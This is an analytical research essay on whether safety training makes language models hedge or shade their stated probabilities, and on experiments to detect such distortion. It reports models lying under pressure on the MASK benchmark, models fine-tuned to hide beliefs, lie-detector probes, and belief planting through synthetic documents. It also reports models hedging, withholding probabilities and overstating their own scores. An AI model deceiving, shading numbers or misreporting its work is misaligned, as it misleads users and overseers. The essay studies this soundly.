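In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) at the investment firm Bridgewater claim more generally that language models hedge towards 50%, probably because of RLHF. A model might say 60% when the right probability is 85%. Or it might say 95% about something certain, with reasoning such as "unexpected things might happen, and we need to be safe". Changing the prompt did little to fix this, so they corrected the final forecast with a formula that makes it more extreme. In its simplest form, this is temperature scaling with a power β above 1. With β = √3, for example, 60% becomes 67% and 85% becomes 95%. They found such a correction essential for the best results.

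But their system combines forecasts from several agents, and combined forecasts can be too moderate even if none of the agents hedge. Suppose two forecasters start at 50% and each finds a separate piece of evidence that justifies 80%. Their average is 80%, but the two pieces of evidence together justify odds of 16 to 1, or about 94%. Researchers had already used this kind of correction on averaged human forecasts, where RLHF can't be the cause of the moderation.

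The correction doesn't always help, either. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) applied it, with β set to √3, to another set of averaged forecasts from language models. The Brier score worsened slightly, from 0.1517 to 0.1542. This rules out severe hedging but not mild hedging. The same correction would worsen a perfectly calibrated forecaster's Brier score by about 0.014 on forecasts of 80%, so the smaller loss here may mean the forecasts were slightly too moderate. It may also mean many were close to 0, 50 or 100%, where the correction changes little.

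### An audit of Claude Opus 4.6

The most detailed recent examples come from FutureSearch, a company that sells forecasting tools. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) tested models on BTF-2, a set of 1,417 questions about events in late 2025. The models could search only a frozen collection of about 15 million documents, so they could not look up the outcomes. An agent using Claude Opus 4.6 had a Brier score of 0.131, the best of the four models compared.

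Expert human forecasters then examined 130 of this agent's forecasts. About half were its least accurate, and the rest were those that did worst compared with a stronger forecasting system that FutureSearch had built. The experts considered most of the 130 forecasts good, but found significant reasoning errors in 24. In one type of error, the agent produced a very good forecast and then retreated to "a more conservative prior". Liptay and colleagues don't say how many of the 24 errors were of this type.

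Schwarz (2026), in *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident*, describes four cases from the audit:

| Event | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1.3 million ballots in New York's mayoral election | 25% | Over 2 million |
| UN Security Council ceasefire resolution without a US veto | 8% | Adopted on 17 November |
| The US or Venezuela confirms direct contact | 10% | Trump called Maduro on 21 November |
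| Argentine peso falls at least 8% by the end of the year | 85% | Fell about 5% |

In the New York case, the agent found that 1.1 million people had voted in the primary. It multiplied this by 1.22, the past ratio of general-election votes to primary votes, and got 1.34 million. But it called the ratio "unstable across cycles" and gave the event a 25% chance. Schwarz thinks the agent "chickened out" of the conclusion it had correctly reached.

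An estimate of 1.34 million doesn't justify much confidence that turnout will exceed 1.3 million. If the estimate had a standard error of 200,000 ballots, the chance would be about 58%. But doubts about the ratio should only have moved the forecast closer to 50%. To reach 25%, the agent must have had a reason to expect turnout well below its own calculation, or a tendency to say that unusual things won't happen.

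The New York forecast therefore shows a different kind of caution from the one Halawi and colleagues described. Their system gave too high a probability to a resignation that didn't happen, whereas Opus gave 8%, 10% and 25% to three events that happened. Avoiding extreme numbers could explain the 20% for McCarthy, but not why a model would give 8% to an event it had good reason to expect. The peso forecast was overconfident. The agent wrote seven paragraphs on why the peso would fall and one bullet point on the election result that made it rally.

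Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues (2024) found in *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* that models tended to guess that most events wouldn't happen. This is a reasonable starting point because in many sets of forecasting questions, most events don't happen. A model could learn this tendency from text about the world, without any safety training.

How the experts selected the forecasts also matters. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of 200 events, about 20 will happen, and those 20 will be among its worst forecasts. But if a model says 60% when it believes 95% and the event happens, the forecast gets a Brier score of 0.16, which would not put it among the model's worst. An audit of a model's worst forecasts is therefore likely to miss ordinary hedging towards 50%.

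Overall, the agent was fairly well calibrated. The miscalibration part of its Brier score was 0.005, equivalent to a typical gap of about 7 percentage points between forecast and frequency. FutureSearch's stronger system also examined how its forecasts might be wrong more often than Opus did. When a model ranked the ten main features of each rationale, this was in the top three for 38% of the stronger system's rationales and 10% of Opus's. FutureSearch had given the stronger system a fixed structure for its rationales, which may explain part of this difference. Still, there is little sign that the agent would have done better by giving less weight to its possible mistakes.

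Schwarz calls the examples rare and conjectures that RLHF may discourage overconfidence so strongly that models won't state well-supported conclusions, or that the behaviour may be an intended safety feature. FutureSearch has since tested newer models on a larger set of questions, BTF-3. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.120 overall and Opus 4.8 scored 0.132, but these scores don't show whether Opus 5 still states less confident probabilities than it calculates.

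### Refusing to give a number

No one seems to have published measurements of how often current models refuse to give patients a probability, or refuse to make sensitive forecasts such as the chance of a terrorist attack. In the experiments on heart and kidney disease by Yamin and colleagues and by Smolin and Wilder, models gave probabilities for hundreds of cases. So models will state medical risks, at least when the prompt reads like a test. They may respond differently to a frightened patient who asks about a lump.

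The models that Yona and colleagues tested declined far more questions when the prompt asked them to hedge. This makes it hard to attribute refusals to training unless researchers use the same prompt before and after training.

Refusals can also make calibration look better than it is. Suppose a model assesses 100 patients, 80 with a 5% risk of some illness and 20 with a 40% risk. It gives the correct figure to each of the 80, but only advises the other 20 to see a doctor. Its measured calibration is perfect, even though it gave no probability to the patients who most needed one. A fair report would give the refusal rate for each level of risk alongside the calibration score.

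Vague answers have a similar effect. People use "possible" for a very wide range of probabilities, so if the model tells a patient that the illness is "possible", it is hard to call the answer insincere whatever the model's credence is. But a model that answers vaguely or refuses to answer may still have a credence. For example, it may decline to estimate the risk and then recommend a biopsy, which is evidence of how likely it considers the illness.

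### Demanding better odds

There is more direct evidence that training for good behaviour can change how much risk a model accepts. In *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024) started with Mistral 7B, a small open model that had received little such training. They trained one copy to be harmless, one to be helpful, one to be honest and one to be all three. They then asked each copy about its attitude to risk and gave it investment decisions to make.

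Most of the original model's answers described it as neutral towards risk. After the combined training, 98% of its answers were risk-averse. It also invested less in a gamble and put less money into a share index when it could choose a government bond instead. Telling the trained models to seek risk didn't easily reverse the change.

In the gamble, the model had $10 and could invest any amount, with a 50% chance of doubling the investment and a 50% chance of losing it. The prompt gave the probability, so a low investment can't come from an overly cautious or mistaken estimate of it, unless the model disbelieved the prompt. But the gamble has no expected profit, so even a slightly risk-averse investor should keep the whole $10. A low investment can therefore show that a model is risk-averse, but not that it is too risk-averse. The choice between shares and bonds is better evidence of excessive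 risk aversion, since investors usually expect shares to earn more.

The training affected forecasts too. Ouyang and colleagues had the models read transcripts of companies' earnings calls and score how much each company's investment would grow. The average score was 0.124 for the original model, 0.050 for the harmless copy and 0.001 for the copy with all three kinds of training. Lower scores can still be better forecasts. Each kind of training on its own made the scores better at predicting what companies actually spent two quarters later, but combining all three removed most of their predictive value.

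Of these studies, this one comes closest to isolating the effect of safety training, but it doesn't fully do so. Training for helpfulness or honesty alone also lowered the investment scores, so the effect wasn't specific to harmlessness. The combined copy was trained on three sets of examples instead of one, and the extra training may have damaged a small model's ability to forecast. Training another copy on the same number of examples without ethical content would help to test this. Mistral 7B is also far weaker than current models, whose developers use much more elaborate training.

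*Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2025) found the opposite tendency, strong risk-taking, in a Llama model and an OLMo model. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) compared six models with 100 people on navigation, medical triage and investment tasks. For each task, it measured how risky a model considered the situation and what the model decided, then estimated how the decisions depended on the perceived risk. Most of the models had stable attitudes to risk, which varied less than people's. The study does not establish whether training caused this.

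Measuring beliefs and decisions separately is better than observing decisions alone, but shading can still distort the result. Suppose a model treats a patient as urgent whenever its credence in a serious illness is above 10%, but always states twice its credence. A researcher would conclude that its threshold is 20%, so it would look less risk-averse than an honest model that makes the same decisions. Risk aversion can also bias the credences that researchers infer from a model's bets.

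### Probabilities that no outcome can settle

Caution is hardest to identify when nobody can check the answer. Claude Opus 4.6 gave a 15% to 20% probability that it is sentient, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic CEO Isn't Sure About Claude AI Consciousness*, which attributes the figure to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the report published with the model. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 rated its probability of being a moral patient, meaning something whose interests matter in their own right, higher than other models had rated theirs. MindStudio's *Claude Opus 5 Claims 41% Odds It's a 'Moral Patient'*, a software vendor's blog post, puts the figure at 41%.

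The 20% figure is for sentience and the 41% figure is for moral patienthood, so the difference doesn't show that Claude became more convinced of its own sentience. Some philosophers think a being could be a moral patient without being sentient, and anyone who takes that possibility seriously should give moral patienthood the higher probability. A model could therefore coherently give both figures at once.

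Training for caution could push the number in any direction, because it isn't clear which answer is cautious. A low probability avoids sensational claims about machine minds, a high one might encourage people to treat AI systems carefully in case they can suffer, and a middling one avoids offending either side. No future event will show whether 41% was too high or too low.

Anthropic also reports that Opus 5 often notes that it can't introspect reliably. That is a reason to give little weight to its impressions of itself, but it could still form a credence about whether it is conscious from scientific theories of consciousness and facts about its own architecture, as a person might when considering whether an octopus is conscious. Researchers could check whether the stated probability stays the same when they reword the question, and whether it fits the model's advice on, say, how much a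 company should spend on the welfare of its AI systems. A match between the probability and the advice would be some evidence of sincerity, though training could have taught the model both.

### Much of the evidence points to overconfidence

Models are usually overconfident when they assess their own work. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of long engineering tasks, each model read the record of its own attempt and predicted its score on hidden tests. Each model also had to name the main risk to its result, which should have lowered its prediction if it had any effect. Every model still overestimated its score, by 13 to 40 points on average. GPT-5.6 Sol and the models on KalshiBench were also overconfident, and ordinary preference training tends to increase stated confidence.

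A model can be overconfident even if safety training has made its stated probabilities more cautious. Suppose 70% of a model's answers are right, and the rest of post-training raises its stated confidence from 70% to 95%. If safety training then lowers that confidence to 90%, the model is better calibrated but still badly overconfident. Detecting this effect requires comparing the same model with and without safety training. Halawi and colleagues, Alur and colleagues, and Schwarz all examined finished models, so they could observe hedging but not find its cause. Ouyang and colleagues compared models before and after training, but they measured choices and investment scores, not stated probabilities.

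That safety training makes models understate their confidence is therefore a plausible guess with little direct support. The evidence that it makes them demand better odds is somewhat stronger, but most of it comes from one small model. Correcting for understated confidence too early could make the probabilities less accurate. With β = √3, the correction changes a stated 90% to about 98%. If the model is right only 70% of the time when it says 90%, this increases the error from 20 points to 28.

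## How can a trained distortion be told apart from real uncertainty?

Suppose a model says that a drug has a 20% chance of causing a serious side effect. It may believe that, or it may believe the chance is 5% and have learned in training to say 20%. Let b be the model's credence and g(b) the probability it states. If the model is sincere, g(b) = b for every b. A researcher sees g(b) but not b, and has to work out whether they differ.

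### Why outcomes and consistency aren't enough

Let c(b) be the share of claims that turn out true when the model's credence is b. Among claims with a stated probability of s, the share that turn out true is

c(g⁻¹(s))

where g⁻¹(s) is the credence that the model states as s. If side effects rated at 20% occur in 5% of cases, the model may be sincere and overestimate the risk, so that c(20%) = 5%. Or its credences may be perfectly calibrated and g(5%) = 20%. It may also believe 10%, which is too high, and then double it. Outcomes reveal only the combined effect of c and g, so collecting more of them doesn't help.

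A model's decisions give some information about whether its stated probabilities are distorted. Yamin and colleagues mention that fine-tuning could lead a model to state systematically distorted probabilities. Their tests check whether decisions carry information about the outcome beyond the stated probability, and whether they shift steadily as that probability rises. But for yes-or-no outcomes, a model can distort its probabilities and still pass both tests, as long as a higher credence always leads to a higher stated probability.

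The proof is short. If g is strictly increasing, each stated probability s corresponds to exactly one credence b, so knowing s is as good as knowing b. Suppose that once we know b, the model's decision a gives no further information about the outcome y. Then

P(y | s, a) = P(y | b, a) = P(y | b) = P(y | s)

and the decision adds nothing to the stated probability either. A higher s also always means a higher b, so decisions that shift steadily with the credence also shift steadily with the stated probability. A model that triples small risks and recommends a scan whenever its credence exceeds 5% therefore looks just like a sincere model that recommends the scan above 15%.

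Less regular shading can fail the tests. If a model states every risk below 10% as 10%, its decisions may still differ between patients it believes are at 1% risk and those it believes are at 9%. A model can also fail if it inflates the risks of drugs but not those of machines. Among cases it rates at 20%, it could then act as if the risk were 5% for drugs and 20% for machines. A sincere model could fail too if its values differed between the topics, as in the earlier example of frail patients.

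### What known payoffs add

Yamin and colleagues' tests allow the model to have any values, so they can't distinguish a 5% threshold from a 15% one. A bet with known payoffs fixes the threshold. The argument below is a derivation rather than a finding, since no published study appears to have used bets in quite this way.

A 2:1 bet, which wins two points or loses one, is worth taking once the credence passes 33.3%. Suppose a researcher offers it on many events and finds that the model switches from refusing to accepting where its stated probability is 20%. If the model accepts whenever its credence passes 33.3%, it must say 20% when it believes 33.3%, so g(33.3%) = 20%. For a bet that wins r points or loses one,

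g(1 / (r + 1)) = stated probability at the switching point

Varying r traces the rest of g. For example, a model might halve the odds of every event before stating its probability, turning 1 to 2 (33.3%) into 1 to 4 (20%). It would switch at stated probabilities of 33.3% for an even bet, 20% at 2:1, 11.1% at 4:1 and 5.3% at 9:1, while a sincere model would switch at 50%, 33.3%, 20% and 10% at the same odds.

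Smolin and Wilder estimated such switching points with their matched decisions, but all their bets paid out if the event happened. With bets on only one side, reluctance to bet can make the stated probability look shaded upward, or hide that it was shaded downward. Also offering the same odds on the event's negation helps to separate reluctance from shading. The researcher can take the stated probability of the negation to be 100% minus that of the event.

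| Model offered 2:1 | Switching point, event | Switching point, negation |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere, takes any bet worth taking | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Sincere, needs a credence of 50% to bet | 50% | 50% |
| Halves the odds, takes any bet worth taking | 20% | 50% |
| Halves the odds, needs a credence of 50% to bet | 33.3% | 66.7% |

Reluctance raises both switching points, while downward shading lowers the switching point for the event and raises the one for the negation. In the third row, the model backs the negation once its credence in the event falls below 66.7%. It states a credence of 66.7% as 50%, which leaves 50% for the negation. In the last row, shading and reluctance cancel out in the bets on the event, so those bets alone would make the model look sincere.

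If shading multiplies the odds by a constant k, the two switching points are enough to calculate it. Let o_E and o_N be the odds that correspond to the switching points for the event and the negation. Then

k = √(o_E / o_N)

and the odds at which the model is really willing to bet are √(o_E × o_N). In the last row, o_E is 0.5 and o_N is 2, so k is 0.5 and the model bets at even odds, which is a credence of 50%.

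Hedging towards 50%, the distortion that Halawi and colleagues suspected, can still look like reluctance to bet under this method. A model that moves every credence halfway to 50% reports 41.7% when it believes 33.3%, and 58.3% when it believes 66.7%. Both its switching points are then 41.7%, the same as those of a sincere model that is slightly reluctant to bet.

Removing the option to refuse solves this problem. The model must buy either a ticket on the event at price q or a ticket on the negation at price 1 − q, each paying one dollar. If it minds losing a cent λ times as much as it enjoys winning one, the ticket on the event is better by

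(1 + λ)(b − q)

so it switches tickets when b equals q, whatever λ is. The stated probability at that point is g(q). The hedging model would switch at 41.7% when the price is 33.3 cents, while a sincere but reluctant one would switch at 33.3%. The prompt should say that the price is random.

These inferences assume that the model understands the payoffs, tries to win, and is equally willing to back either side. They also assume that its credence is the same when it bets as when it states a probability. Copying the same reasoning into both chats helps keep it the same, provided the reasoning contains no number. If the reasoning includes a distorted estimate such as "about 20%", the model may bet on that number, and its switching points will then look sincere.

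Random variation in the stated probabilities can also look like shading. Suppose most of the model's credences are near 10%. In many of the cases it rates at 33%, it will then have stated a number above its credence by chance. It will refuse many bets on these events and accept many bets against them, as it would if it were shading upwards. Averaging several stated probabilities for each case reduces this error, as does choosing cases spread evenly around the threshold.

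### Before and after safety training

Bets might show that a model is shading its stated probabilities, but not that safety training is the cause. To find the cause, researchers could take two copies of the same post-trained model and train one on the developer's safety examples and the other on an equal number of ordinary examples. Each copy's bets would then show whether its credences had changed along with its stated probabilities. If they had, researchers could compare the new credences with outcomes to see whether they were more accurate.

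The control copy shows which changes come from extra training in general. Comparing a base model with the finished product is much less informative, because the two also differ in instruction tuning and often in how well they understand a bet. The earlier version may not state its true beliefs either. If it was overstating its confidence, safety training could bring its stated confidence closer to what it believes.

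### Matching sensitive questions with neutral ones

If safety training causes shading, the effect should be largest on subjects where the training encouraged caution. Researchers could show a model the same table of figures twice, once labeled as patients who reacted to a drug and once as machines that developed a fault. If the model states a probability of 20% for the patients and 12% for the machines, the figures can't explain the difference. But the model might believe that hospitals under-report side effects, so researchers still need to check whether its bets match the probabilities it states.

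*Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) uses a related design, in which a model knows the contents of several urns and reads a report about a draw. The description of whoever made the report varies. The researchers can calculate the exact probability, so they can measure how far each answer is from it. They removed advice from the prompt that hedging towards 0.5 would lose points, because in a pilot it moved the result of one session from 0.5 to 1.0. Although this was only one session, it shows why the wording has to be identical in both halves of a matched pair.

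Real questions with known outcomes are closer to what people ask, but harder to match with each other. A model may overestimate the risk of plane crashes because news reports mention them so often, even if it isn't shading its answer. Two questions about equally frequent events can also differ in difficulty.

Missing answers can distort this comparison as well as calibration scores. Jackson and colleagues found that models were less likely to explain probabilities when a scenario was severe or the user sounded anxious (cited in Cerda-Mardini and colleagues). Lu (2025) tested 12 models in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, and two DeepSeek models left nine questions about China and Taiwan unanswered. Lu attributes this to censorship in the company's official service.

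### Changing the role or the audience

If a model shades its probabilities because it is speaking as a careful assistant, giving it a different role might remove the distortion. Lu tested a version of this idea on Metaculus questions from the second half of 2024, using the same news articles with two prompts. One told the model it was an expert forecaster and asked for a probability. The other asked for a script, set on the day the question resolved, in which the forecasters Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock discuss the event.

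Most models forecast worse in the script. Brier scores rose from 0.135 to 0.199 for o3 and from 0.181 to 0.235 for Claude 3.6 Sonnet, but barely changed for Qwen3-235B, from 0.192 to 0.187. If the direct prompt had caused severe shading and the script had removed it, the scores should have improved.

But besides changing the role, Lu's prompt stressed that the two forecasters never get things wrong, because otherwise the model sometimes wrote a scene in which they regretted a mistake. Characters who are never wrong and are speaking after the event have good reason to sound certain. If a model with a credence of 70% reports 100%, its expected Brier score rises from 0.21 to 0.30, so false certainty alone could account for the worse scores. The result is weak evidence about whether the direct forecasts were distorted.

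A narrower test would ask for a number each time, such as one patient's risk, and change only whether the patient, a specialist or an insurer will read it. If the number changes but the model's bets on that patient don't, the model is probably adjusting the number to suit the reader. The prompt should make clear that the reader knows nothing extra about the case, since a frightened patient may have symptoms that the notes leave out.

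A role can also change what the model believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, another company's model. Gemini was then very hard to persuade otherwise, which they take as a sign that it had really updated its belief about its identity. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have the same effect. So a model that gives a higher risk estimate when told it is a cautious doctor might be shading the estimate, playing a part or reasoning differently.

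### Putting the model under pressure

Honesty tests compare what a model says with and without pressure. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) use 1,500 examples, each about a checkable claim such as the US poverty rate in 2020. They ask the model about the claim neutrally three times, and add two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. If the answers agree, they count as the model's belief. A separate prompt gives the model a reason to say something else, for example by asking it to write misleading publicity. If the model then contradicts its belief, the researchers record a lie.

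The share of lies ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. On a sample of 150 examples, hand-assigned labels agreed with the automated ones 86.4% of the time. When the researchers removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether it had told the truth, its answers matched the labels in 83.6% of cases. Newer models may lie less. *Lies We Can See* (2026) reran the public test on 12 models and found that GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini scored high on honesty.

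MASK is limited as a test for trained distortion because it treats the model's neutral answer as its belief, and safety training would probably affect that answer too. A model that always said 20% when it believed 5% would give the same answer with and without pressure, and so pass. The test also sorts statements into definite values, so saying 80% instead of 60% might not count as a lie. A version for probabilities would record how far the number moves under pressure, but it would still miss any distortion present in both answers.

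A model that contradicts itself under pressure may also be writing fiction rather than being dishonest. In one MASK prompt, the model plays a secret agent whom the president questions about a security breach. Smith and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro answered in the style of a novel, describing the agent's posture and steady voice. When they asked Gemini who would write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

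### Looking inside the model

Researchers could train a probe to read a model's credences on neutral questions, where they have less reason to expect the model to shade its answers, and then apply the probe to sensitive questions. If the probe gives 5% when the model answers 20%, the model may be shading its answer. But this works only if the model represents credences in the same way on both kinds of question, a standard Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity.

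Probes also seem to work worst when training has instilled the false statements, which is the case that matters here. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to hide something. One treated the user as a woman, using feminine forms when translating the user's words into French, but denied knowing the user's gender. The researchers tested several lie detectors, scoring each by the average of its accuracy on lies and its accuracy on honest answers, so guessing scores 0.50.

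| Detector | Models told to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the statement | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Token probabilities of unrelated answers | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Fine-tuning seems to have caused the drop in the score of the probe on the follow-up reply. The probe still scored 0.85 when a prompt, instead of training, made the model hide the user's gender. The other two detectors did badly in both cases, so the kind of lie may explain their failure.

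Another language model that read the reasoning did better, scoring 0.82 on the trained models. If a model calculates a 5% risk and then writes that it will say 20% to be safe, a reader can see the distortion. But Cooney and colleagues had kept only examples in which the hidden belief was visible in the reasoning, which made distortions easier to detect this way. A model could also adjust its estimate without mentioning it in its reasoning.

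### Planting a belief to test the detector

A positive result from any of these tests is hard to interpret unless researchers know how often the test is wrong. Suppose a detector flags 90% of shaded answers and 10% of sincere ones. If one answer in ten is shaded, half of the flagged answers will be sincere. To measure these error rates, researchers need cases where they already know what the model believes.

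Researchers can create such cases by planting a belief in a model. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) generated tens of thousands of documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated a false claim as true, then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on them. One claim was that cakes normally bake at 450°F rather than 350°F. They checked whether the model used the claim in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and whether it maintained the claim when challenged.

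Most beliefs planted this way survived challenges, including four rounds of argument with another model. Claims placed in a prompt also affected related tasks, but the model often abandoned them when challenged. Planting was least effective for claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

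A specially trained probe could still tell most planted falsehoods from truths, although not the most plausible ones. Slocum and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove that the model disbelieves the falsehoods, because the documents used to plant them differ from ordinary text in other ways, such as containing more words that express surprise.

To test for shading, researchers could plant a made-up frequency in a model, such as an invented drug causing a rash in 5% of patients. A model that believes this should have a credence of about 5% that a randomly chosen patient on the drug will get the rash. The researchers could then train one copy to say 20% and check whether the tests detect the difference.

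Tracing g requires many frequencies, and planting them one at a time would take a lot of training. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a single model to believe whatever claim appears in a marked part of its prompt. On simple questions about new claims, Qwen3-8B acted on the claim without citing the prompt 9% of the time before training, and 86% after training on 10,000 other claims. These beliefs held up less well under challenge than beliefs planted individually. This weakness matters because a model that merely follows its prompt has no credence of its own to distort.

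Sutradhar and Roger also rewarded the model for not mentioning the prompt, which raised the belief rate further. They caution that this training targeted the behaviour they used to measure belief, so the higher rate is less trustworthy. Similarly, if researchers trained a model to bet as though the risk were 5%, its bets would no longer be independent evidence that it believed 5%.

Training a copy of a model to say 20% when it believes 5% can also change its belief, or teach it to say 20% automatically without believing it. Researchers have to confirm that the copy still believes 5%, but Cooney and colleagues point out that this is a form of lie detection. Only models whose lies can be detected in some way can pass the check. Using different kinds of evidence for the check and the test reduces the problem. For example, researchers could confirm the belief by asking how many tubes of rash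 cream a clinic should order for 1,000 patients, then test whether the model's bets reveal the distortion.

### A combined experiment

A full experiment could begin with a model that has had no safety training. Researchers would plant frequencies for 200 invented drugs and 200 invented machines, in pairs with matching frequencies between 5% and 95%. They would then make four copies:

- a safety copy, trained on the developer's safety examples
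- a control copy, trained on as many ordinary examples
- a shading copy, trained to double the odds whenever it states a medical risk
- a believing copy, trained on documents that report higher medical risks

The people analysing the results should not know which copy is which. For each case, the model would reason without giving a number, and the researchers would paste that reasoning into separate chats. In some chats, they would ask for a probability and vary the intended reader. In others, they would offer the model 2:1 bets on the event and on its negation, or make it choose between tickets at random prices. In another, they would ask for practical advice without mentioning probabilities or points. They would also repeat the experiment with real medical and mechanical questions whose outcomes they know, to see whether the results depend on planted beliefs.

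The table shows the results to expect from the 2:1 bets on medical risks if the assumptions hold. In this example, shading doubles the odds, and a reluctant model needs a credence of at least 50% to bet.

| What training changed | Stated risk | Switching point, harm | Switching point, no harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Same | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| The credence | Higher | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Only the stated probability | Higher | 50% | 20% |
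| Only the willingness to bet | Same | 50% | 50% |
| The stated probability and the willingness to bet | Higher | 66.7% | 33.3% |

The analysis should first detect shading in the shading copy and find none in the believing copy. If it can't, its result for the safety copy is weak evidence. Safety training would be the likely cause of shading if the safety copy showed the pattern in the third or fifth row for drugs but not for machines, and the control copy didn't show it at all. If the bets matched the shaded numbers but the practical advice still fitted the planted frequencies, the model may have calculated its bets from the numbers it had learned to state.

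With 200 cases spread evenly in log-odds and a model whose choices are fairly noisy (a slope of 1 in Smolin and Wilder's equation), the standard error of a switching point would be about 0.2 in log-odds. A distortion that doubled the odds would shift the switching point by 0.69, which would be easy to detect. One that raised a 5% risk to 6% would shift it by only 0.19, so detecting it would take thousands of cases.
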